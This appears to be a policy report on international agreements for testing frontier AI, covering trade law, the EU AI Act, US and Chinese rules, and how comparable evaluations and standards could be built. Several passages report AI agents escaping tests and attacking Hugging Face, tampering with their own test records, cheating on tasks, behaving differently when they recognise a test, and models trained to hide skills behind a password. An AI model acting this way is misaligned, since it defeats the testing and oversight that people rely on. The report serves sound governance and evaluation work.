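Negotiators could agree to assess how a developer tests all its models, with spot checks on individual ones. They could also put thresholds in an annex that technical experts can revise without a new treaty, and allow temporary restrictions while a dispute continues. Governments may resist these options because each gives officials or experts more discretion, but a fixed list of tests and limits would be out of date before most parliaments had ratified it.

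### A good or a service

It isn't clear which World Trade Organization rules apply to frontier models. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers products, but paying for answers from GPT-6 Astra over the internet looks more like buying a service. Services come under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in which each country lists the sectors it will open to foreign suppliers and the conditions it will impose.

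These promises are patchy for services supplied from one country to a customer in another. Negotiators in the early 1990s thought this trade was insignificant for most sectors, and only about 30% of members' market-access commitments on it have no limitations, according to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*.

A government might block remote access to a model because no recognised institute has tested it. If the model is a good, its home state could argue that the testing rule is an unnecessary obstacle to trade. If it is a service, the case would depend largely on whether the government had promised to open that market. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* describes the classification as unresolved and as a strategic choice, since it determines which law applies. The WTO seems unlikely to settle the question soon. Its work programme on electronic commerce was meant to do so for digital products,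 but IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* notes that members were still negotiating after 25 years. AI inside a car or a robot is even harder to classify, because the machine itself is clearly a good.

An AI agreement can avoid much of this by defining its own scope, for example by covering any model above a given level of capability, however the developer supplies it. Meltzer proposes new commitments in trade deals, modelled on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), under which countries would base their AI rules on international standards and work towards recognising each other's AI audits. That would be quicker than waiting for the WTO, but negotiators would have to add a duty to keep dangerous models off the market, which the TBT Agreement lacks.

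### Why aircraft and medicines are closer comparisons

Some features of frontier AI make an agreement easier. One is that it has few producers. The six longest leads in Epoch AI's ranking all belong to OpenAI or Anthropic, and Bot Populi, a publication on digital policy, calls AI markets extraordinarily concentrated. Regulators could identify every leading developer, which they could not do with all the factories that make a product such as kettles. Developers also want foreign customers and need specialised chips, and other governments could withhold access to either.

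Large fixed costs limit the number of producers, but less than they appear to. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it labels this figure speculative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released eight months later, has almost the same score and was trained with about a seventh as much computation. Staying at the frontier is expensive, but reaching last year's frontier quickly gets cheaper, so an agreement would have to cover more developers over time, or its parties would have to accept that older dangers will spread.

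Aircraft and medicines share more of these features with frontier AI than household goods do. A handful of companies make large airliners. A new medicine, like a new model, costs a great deal to develop and often little to copy. Long before the first sale, a company needs regulators' permission to fly a prototype or give an experimental drug to volunteers. After approval, aircraft makers must get major design changes approved, and drug companies must report serious side effects. These rules deal with harm before release and changes after testing, which rules for household goods such as kettles mostly ignore. A plane crash can also kill people on the ground who aren't customers of the airline.

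The comparison with aircraft and medicines has limits. Regulators can ground an aircraft or withdraw a medicine, but they cannot withdraw a model's weights once they are published. Years of testing make much less sense for a model that may lead the field for seven weeks than for an aircraft design that may fly for decades. AI agents can also tamper with the records of their own tests, as the ExploitGym agents did.

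Drug trials and test flights also differ from the Hugging Face attack, which harmed an outsider. Volunteers in a trial have agreed to take a risk, and test pilots know their job is dangerous. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses may be a closer comparison for harm during development, because an escaped virus could hurt people who have never heard of the research. That precedent is less encouraging, since the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors to check what such laboratories do.

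## What today's agreements on frontier AI testing require

No international agreement on frontier AI testing sets a penalty for breaking it. Existing penalties come from domestic law in the EU, China and a few American states, and they apply to companies rather than countries. The table below lists the main arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who it covers | What it asks for | Who checks | What follows a breach |
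|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Testing institutes of nine countries and the EU | Shared testing methods | Nobody | No stated penalty |
| Memoranda between institutes | The two institutes that sign | Exchange of information, some joint work | The two institutes | No stated penalty |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments, nine companies | Comparable evaluations, disclosure, ways to shut models down | National authorities and, "as appropriate", independent evaluators | No stated penalty |
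| US–China channel and dialogue | The two governments | Warnings about AI incidents, regular talks | Nobody | No stated penalty |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | For the riskiest models: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, limits on market access |
| US review before release | Companies that volunteer | Access to new models for up to 30 days | Federal agencies | No stated penalty |
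| White House Accord | Six American companies | Internal controls, an auditor, a board review | An auditor the company hires and its own board | No stated penalty |
| Laws in California, New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | Large frontier developers | A published safety framework, risk assessments, incident reports | State officials, plus outside auditors in Illinois | Civil fines, up to $1 million per violation in California |
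| China's generative AI rules | Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public | A security assessment and registration | The Cyberspace Administration of China | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |

### Memoranda between testing institutes

The Network cannot make its members follow the guidance it completed in July 2026. Some pairs of institutes have signed memoranda of understanding, which record what two bodies intend to do together and usually have no legal force.

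Canada's and South Korea's institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in July 2026. They will exchange information on risks, methods and evaluations, and support compatible standards for evaluating frontier models. The head of the Korean institute calls the institute a sherpa and not a regulator in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). Britain's AISI has a similar agreement with Australia's newly created institute that includes joint research and staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*.

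The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026 is the most ambitious of the three on standards. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes plans for compatible standards that would help each country recognise good security practice. The two governments will also pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Their only promise on testing is to explore "coordinated evaluation activities". None of the three deals, as announced, obliges an institute to test a particular model or accept its partner's result.

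The lack of penalties matters little while institutes share only testing methods, but it would matter more if an institute had to share an embarrassing result about a developer from its own country.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security in Paris. Press counts of the signatories differ, but the official text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the declaration remains open to them.

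The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown commitment covers the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

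The most demanding passage commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. How much this requires depends on the country. Britain has no statutory definition of acceptable risk from frontier models, so a company there has little to comply with. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, did not sign.

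Other commitments are worded more loosely. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On serious incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of sharing information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so a government that shared nothing could plausibly claim to have complied.

### The United States and China

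Talks on AI between American and Chinese officials in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In November 2024, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

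At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump also set limits on openness, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

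The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Communication had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that before the next summit, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

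In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on one point, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent called this one of the trip's major achievements, but the report includes nothing from him about the incident channel or an exchange on testing. Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. In its summary, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

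An agreement to maintain an incident channel should be among the easier ones for rivals to keep. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, both governments would want Beijing to know that the intrusion was not deliberate. Neither would gain much from staying silent, so the channel can probably work without penalties. It needs a definition of an incident and someone to answer at each end.

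### Summits and trade agreements

Agreements with more members have had weaker requirements. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. It calls for a "Trusted AI Commons", which Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) describes as a voluntary, non-binding library of tools, benchmarks and good practice.

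Ministers from all members of the G20 group of large economies, including China and Russia, took a different approach a few weeks before the Washington summit, when they endorsed the American-drafted Carolina Principles. Under the non-binding principles, governments should avoid creating new AI regulators, consider the cost of delaying new products, and work more closely with industry to vet new technologies, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. G20 leaders are due to adopt the principles at their Miami summit in mid-December.

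A country that adopted the advice could still test models through an existing agency. But creating a new regulator with the power to block releases would go against that advice. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister has promised to make AI central to it.

Trade and digital economy agreements are legally binding, but their AI clauses require little. Under the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020, members "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI, wording that would make a breach very hard to prove.

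Clauses about software may have more practical effect. The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each country from demanding access to a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling its software. Regulators may still require the code for a specific investigation or inspection. A rule requiring every foreign developer to hand over its code before release might therefore break the agreement, but a test through the model's ordinary interface probably would not. The clause predates today's frontier models, and it is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code.

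### The EU's AI Act

The EU has the broadest binding rules on frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and finds that these rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. The EU rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

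The AI Act's strictest duties, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

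It will probably need that power. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just below the threshold, and that GPT-5, which has almost the same score, was well above it. A fixed computation threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

A Code of Practice published in 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Companies can sign it or show compliance in another way. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

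The Code matters most on external testing. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told journalists that the AI Act obliges companies with very capable models to have external experts test them. CSIS finds no such mandate in the text of the Act. The Code calls on its signatories to obtain independent external evaluations, with some exceptions, so the duty is clearer for companies that signed it.

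On 2 August 2026, enforcement began and the Commission gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support testing (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

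A fine of 3% of annual turnover equals only about eleven days of sales. A developer might accept that to keep a lead of several weeks, especially if it thought the Commission might not find out. Losing access to the European market would cost far more and is probably the stronger deterrent.

The first real case concerns the incidents of summer 2026, when agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It has asked how many there were and which took place in Europe. By early December it had sent only requests for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

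It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models already on the market, not those still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during tests unless a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Other people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

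Under the official's reading, the Commission could punish some escapes after they happen, but the AI Office could not inspect a test environment beforehand and demand better isolation, which might have prevented the attack. If the companies challenge even this reading in court, it may take years to settle how far Europe's main safety law applies inside a developer's laboratory.

### Federal promises in the United States

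The US government has no general power to stop a company from releasing a model that fails a safety evaluation. It came close to seeking one after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. A senior White House adviser said the administration was studying an order that would bar companies from releasing models with serious security implications until the models were "proven safe".

The order Trump signed in June was much weaker. It asks companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release, but they can decline (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Five companies have agreements that let the US testing institute evaluate their models before release: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Later in June, the government used binding export controls to cut off foreigners'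 access to two Anthropic models, so it can compel a company when it finds a suitable law.

A frontier model typically leads for about seven weeks, so a company that submits to the full thirty-day review while its rival skips it could lose more than half of its time in the lead. This gives each company a reason to skip the review. The arrangement is more likely to last if the government works quickly or all the leading companies take part.

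On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord, which *Superintelligence Accord* (Silva, 2026) describes as a one-page voluntary pledge. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the accord's four points focus on internal controls and independent audits, and that the White House calls it "morally binding".

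The companies and the administration added deadlines to the accord on 3 December, and CNA lists them. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a committee of independent directors "will aim to" review its compliance. The accord is still nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor.

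The deadlines make some breaches easy to spot, because anyone will be able to see in January which companies have announced a process. It will be harder to tell whether the controls work. The people best placed to judge that will be auditors whom the companies hire and directors who owe their duties to the companies' shareholders. An auditor who expects to be replaced after a critical report has a reason to be lenient.

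### Three state laws

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's S.B. 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois approved S.B. 315 in 2026. All three require large developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess their models for catastrophic risks and take steps to reduce those risks.

These laws mostly turn companies' own promises into legal duties. A developer in California still sets its own thresholds, but it can be fined for ignoring them, which makes the law stronger than the Seoul commitments. A company with a vague framework can still comply easily. California's law also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, so it covers some risks that arise before release.

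The states disagree about whether to require outside evaluation. Legislators in New York and California put mandatory third-party evaluation or audits into their bills and then took them out. California now requires developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, while Illinois kept its mandate. For reporting incidents, New York sets a 72-hour deadline, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is.

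The laws define catastrophe narrowly. According to CSIS, the American bills usually set the threshold at more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack fell far below both. The fines are also small relative to a large developer's revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a developer with annual sales of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

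An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS finds that none of the newer state bills includes this requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic have since accepted a version of the requirement in the Paris Declaration, which carries no fines for noncompliance.

Even these modest laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House wants Congress to replace them with a light federal framework.

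### China's testing rules

China requires testing, but mainly for content. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the public a service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can order changes or suspend a service.

Under a national standard, companies put sample questions to the model and check that at least 90% of its answers are acceptable and that it refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The risks listed in the standard include challenges to the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. These thresholds are backed by a regulator, and Britain and the US federal government have no equivalent. But a model could pass and still be very good at hacking, because the test covers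 only what the model will say to the public.

The Chinese rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so China and the EU have a similar gap at the stage where the agents escaped in 2026. Recognising each other's tests would not close it.

### How well companies have kept voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release, protecting model weights and publicly reporting models' abilities and limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric based on these commitments to score each company on its public disclosures.

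The sixteen companies scored 53% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guards its weights carefully but publishes nothing about its methods gets no marks, even though there are good reasons to keep security arrangements private. The 17% therefore probably understates actual security. But outsiders cannot tell a secretive company from a careless one, and this is a serious weakness because no inspector checks whether companies keep their promise.

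Signatories of the 2024 Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, which makes this point easier to check. Twenty companies have now signed, according to CSIS, and METR counted twelve with published policies in late 2025. At least eight signatories therefore had no published policy well after the deadline, and the commitments set no penalty for missing it.

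The existence of a published framework is also weak evidence of its quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside it is responsible. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or which capabilities would make it pause development.

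The companies had never promised to meet all 65 criteria, so a company that scored 35% did not necessarily break its commitments on the rest. But a framework that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which suggests that much of the shortfall arises because companies decline to do what a competitor already does. A government could require those practices without waiting for new research.

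## Common standards and comparable test results

A government that wants to require good testing, or to compare its results with another country's, needs a written standard for evaluators to follow. For most goods, international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, or its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two share a basic procedure for developing standards and run a joint committee on AI.

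### Three years for a standard

Suppose manufacturers want a common way to measure how hot a kettle's handle gets. A national body proposes the project, the relevant technical committee votes to start it, and experts write a working draft. The committee can then circulate a committee draft for comment. It may send out successive versions until members reach consensus (Standards Norway, 2024). All national bodies then have 12 weeks to comment and vote on a draft international standard. According to ISO, the draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The standard is then published, sometimes after another ballot on the final text.

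This process takes up to 36 months by default, though shorter routes exist, according to Standards Norway's training course *Opplæringstrinn II*. Thirty-six months is about 22 times as long as a typical frontier model keeps its lead. Once a standard is complete, standards bodies generally review it at least once every five years, according to the AI Standards Hub.

These standards are voluntary, but the WTO's TBT Agreement gives them legal weight. Article 2.4 requires a country that regulates a product to base its rule on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly complete, unless the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective. Article 2.5 presumes that a safety rule that follows the standard is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Article 5.4 applies a similar duty to test procedures.

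In 2002, the EU lost a case that Peru had brought under Article 2.4. The EU had allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines", while an international food standard allowed related species to use the word with a qualifier, such as "Peruvian sardines".

An ISO standard for testing frontier models could therefore constrain countries that voted against it, if the models count as products. The Network's guidance probably could not, because WTO judges accept a body as an international standard-setter only if all WTO members can join. In 2012 they refused that status to a dolphin-protection agreement that admitted new countries by invitation. Even with an ISO standard, a government could plausibly argue that a three-year-old test was now ineffective.

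AI standards have been slow too. The ISO and IEC committee on AI dates from 2017, and its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared at the end of 2023. An auditor can use it to check that a company assesses risks and keeps records, but it sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they agreed to let late drafts skip the usual final vote. Those standards deal with high-risk uses such as hiring, while for frontier models the EU relies on its Code of Practice.

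### How laboratories show that they agree

Two laboratories can follow the same standard and still get different results, so laboratories that test goods have ways to check whether their results are comparable. Before a laboratory measures the lead in a kettle's metal, it can measure a reference material, a sample whose lead content specialists have already established. If its reading doesn't match the established value, the laboratory knows that there is a problem with its instruments or procedure.

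In a proficiency test, an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories, which measure them without knowing the right answer. Each reports its result with an uncertainty, for example 64 ± 1 micrograms. A common way to judge the result is

**E = (x − X) / √(U² + V²)**

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the reference value, and U and V are their uncertainties, usually set so that the true value should lie within them about 95% of the time. An E between −1 and 1 is a pass. If the reference value is 61 ± 1, the laboratory that reported 64 ± 1 gets an E of about 2.1 and fails. Either it measured badly or it was too confident.

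An open-weight model could serve as a reference material, because every institute can download identical weights. But institutes would have no established correct result to compare theirs with, because nobody knows a model's true ability independently of the tests.

### Joint tests by the Network

The Network's institutes have published three joint testing exercises, of which the late 2024 pilot was the closest to a proficiency test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks that were mostly too easy for it. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to study the process of joint testing.

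On school mathematics problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 96.4% in the United States' and 94.8% in Britain's. The institutes shared their code and logs and found two causes for the difference. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. After the fix, the model scored 96.2% in Singapore's test.

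Debugging could not settle the disagreement on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other teams gave basic instructions. The American team measured a score of 82.7 ± 0.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3 ± 0.4. The gap between the American and British scores is about 19 times their combined 95% margin if the reported margins are 95% ranges, and more than 9 times if they are standard errors. The reported margins evidently leave out the largest source of uncertainty, the evaluator's choice of method. If the test had measured a dangerous ability, the British result would have made the model seem safer than it was.

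The multilingual exercise of early 2025 was larger but provided much less comparison between institutes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on over 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get past safeguards. Singapore ran all the tests, and Japan and Australia each repeated one language on slightly different computer set-ups. Most institutes translated prompts and graded answers.

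On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly lower than English. A third AI model also graded the answers, and its grades differed from the human graders' on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, most often because it accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help.

Local law also affected what counted as harmful. One prompt treated *The Waste Land* as a work under copyright, but the Canadian graders pointed out that T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Institutes may need different answer keys for such a question even if it is translated perfectly.

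Taking part in an exercise also does not show that an institute can evaluate a model on its own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part in the multilingual exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation.

The latest exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the first part, in which Singapore gave two unnamed models simulated tools and tested them in nine languages on tasks that could lead them to commit fraud or leak private information. The models behaved acceptably in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. Graders disagreed about what was acceptable in some tasks, such as sending a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. According to UK AISI's *International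 joint testing exercise*, the two models used as judges disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of cases.

A model could also score well on safety because it lacks the ability to carry out a harmful request. One model leaked less information in Farsi than in English. The Canadian graders think this was because it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and they expect it to become less safe as its Farsi improves.

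In the other part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-weight models hacking tasks and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), brought almost no extra successes. On about half of the tasks in the easier benchmark, the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single run could easily mislead. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts.

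Their report is also inconsistent. Its detailed results show that raising the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random, hurt Model E's performance and hardly affected Model F's. Its summary of findings reverses the two models, as does UK AISI's web page. An outsider can catch the mistake only because the institutes published the detailed results.

Neither the multilingual report nor the agent report lists the United States, home to the leading developers, as a participant. Within the Network's joint exercises, it has therefore compared its results with other members' only in the pilot, which used an open model and easy questions. Outside those exercises, the American and British institutes jointly tested two closed models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in late 2024.

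### What evaluators should report

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses many of these problems. It builds on a draft by NIST, the American standards agency, and came out twenty months after the Network's first meeting, which is fast compared with ISO's usual pace. The main items that evaluators should record or report are below.

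| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the test measures and what it leaves out |
| Model | The exact version, and which company's computers ran it |
| Settings | Prompts, temperature, reasoning effort and number of attempts, including options tried and dropped |
| Safeguards | Whether they were on, why, and any methods used to get past them |
| Scoring | The grading rules, and how well a judge model agrees with people |
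| Uncertainty | Standard errors or a similar range |
| Recognition | Any remark by the model suggesting that it noticed the test, and the likely effect |

Evaluators should also keep complete logs and record which version of the code they used. As a starting point, they should use 70–80% of the questions to improve their prompts and settings, and save the other 20–30% for the final score. Otherwise they may tune the prompts to the particular questions and overstate what the model can do.

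Under the guidance, evaluators should always grade answers the same way but may prompt models differently, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. This is sensible, but the American and British teams could both have followed the guidance and still published reading test scores nine points apart, although readers would have known why.

The guidance covers only automated tests in which software or another model grades the answers. It leaves out agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. These matter most for an agreement on dangerous models. AISI says the Network will turn to agents next.

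ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian institute, calls for sharing enough information to let others understand and trust a result, but makes an exception for sensitive details, such as questions about biological weapons or ways to break safeguards. Publishing these could help attackers, and developers' models might learn the answers in training. Institutes will therefore need a confidential way to check one another's most important tests.

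### One model, several scores

Two evaluations of leading models in 2026 show how much can depend on choices that a summary would leave out.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length defined as how long a skilled person would need. In June, it gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. For example, suppose a model tries 100 four-hour tasks, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator excludes those attempts. The time horizon is therefore below four hours under the first scoring method and above four hours under the other two.

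None of these choices is simply wrong. A company that wants to know whether the model can do honest work should count cheating as failure. A government worried about cyberattacks might want to know how the model cheated, because breaking out of a test can take real hacking skill.

The other case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. On 3 September the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the puzzles, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. The higher score may be more relevant to a safety evaluation, because a determined user would also choose the better software. If a treaty set a limit at 80% without naming the harness, Astra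 would exceed it with one harness but not the other.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. In English-language tests, Seah and colleagues found at least two cases of this for one agent and five for the other. One agent invented personal details and filled in an application for a US social security number, then warned that people should use "such simulations responsibly". Noticing the test may have made the agent less careful, so the test could have made it look more dangerous than it is.

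The opposite error is more worrying. In 2025, Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals linked to recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. This is better evidence than a model's remarks because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect, but it required access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. The Network's *Best Practice* warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so. A behavioural test that finds no misbehaviour therefore deserves less trust than a cyber test in which the model's attack succeeds, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks if the test is secure.

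### Limits, procedures and rules that update

Negotiators can write a standard as a fixed threshold, as a procedure, or as a rule that changes with the technology.

A fixed threshold makes a breach easy to identify if the agreement also specifies the test set-up. But it becomes outdated as models improve. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1% in March 2026, so a limit that seemed distant in spring could have been useless by autumn. Thresholds also require governments to agree on how much danger to accept, and a government whose developer is close to the limit has a reason to argue for a higher one.

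Process standards specify how developers and institutes should test, what to record and who must review the results. They last longer because evaluators should report settings and uncertainty whichever model is most advanced. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, requires evaluations to be reproducible, measure what they are meant to measure, and provide evidence about real use. But a developer can follow every step and still release a dangerous model.

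Rules that update automatically need less renegotiation. Japan's Top Runner programme sets future efficiency targets for appliances based on the best products already on the market. An AI agreement could similarly cover every model that scores within a set distance of the highest score on an agreed index. This would fit with *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), which defines frontier AI by its capabilities, not by a fixed amount of computation. Somebody would still have to maintain the index, and its owner would have a lot of influence over which models are covered.

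Automatic updating works better for deciding which models to test than for deciding how much danger is acceptable. A model that can help build a biological weapon is no safer when its competitors can do the same. It may also be no safer after newer models overtake it, so that alone should not remove it from the agreement.

Process standards could probably come first, starting with a common test report based on the Network's guidance. Institutes already want comparable results, and agreeing on a report commits nobody to delaying a release. Interest extends beyond the Network. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose contributors include Chinese companies and the British Standards Institution, rank comparable and reviewable safety evaluations as their first priority for coordination. They also find that most of the 24 countries they assessed are weaker in technical safety and evaluation than in setting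 up institutions, so many governments would need help to produce such a report.

The next step could be regular proficiency tests, ideally using a model whose hidden abilities the organiser knows. Researchers can already train a model to conceal a skill until it receives a password. An organiser could send such a model to every institute and see which ones find the skill. Unlike the pilot, this test would have a known right answer. A pass would not prove that an institute could find everything in a new frontier model, but repeated failures would be strong evidence of a weakness in its testing.

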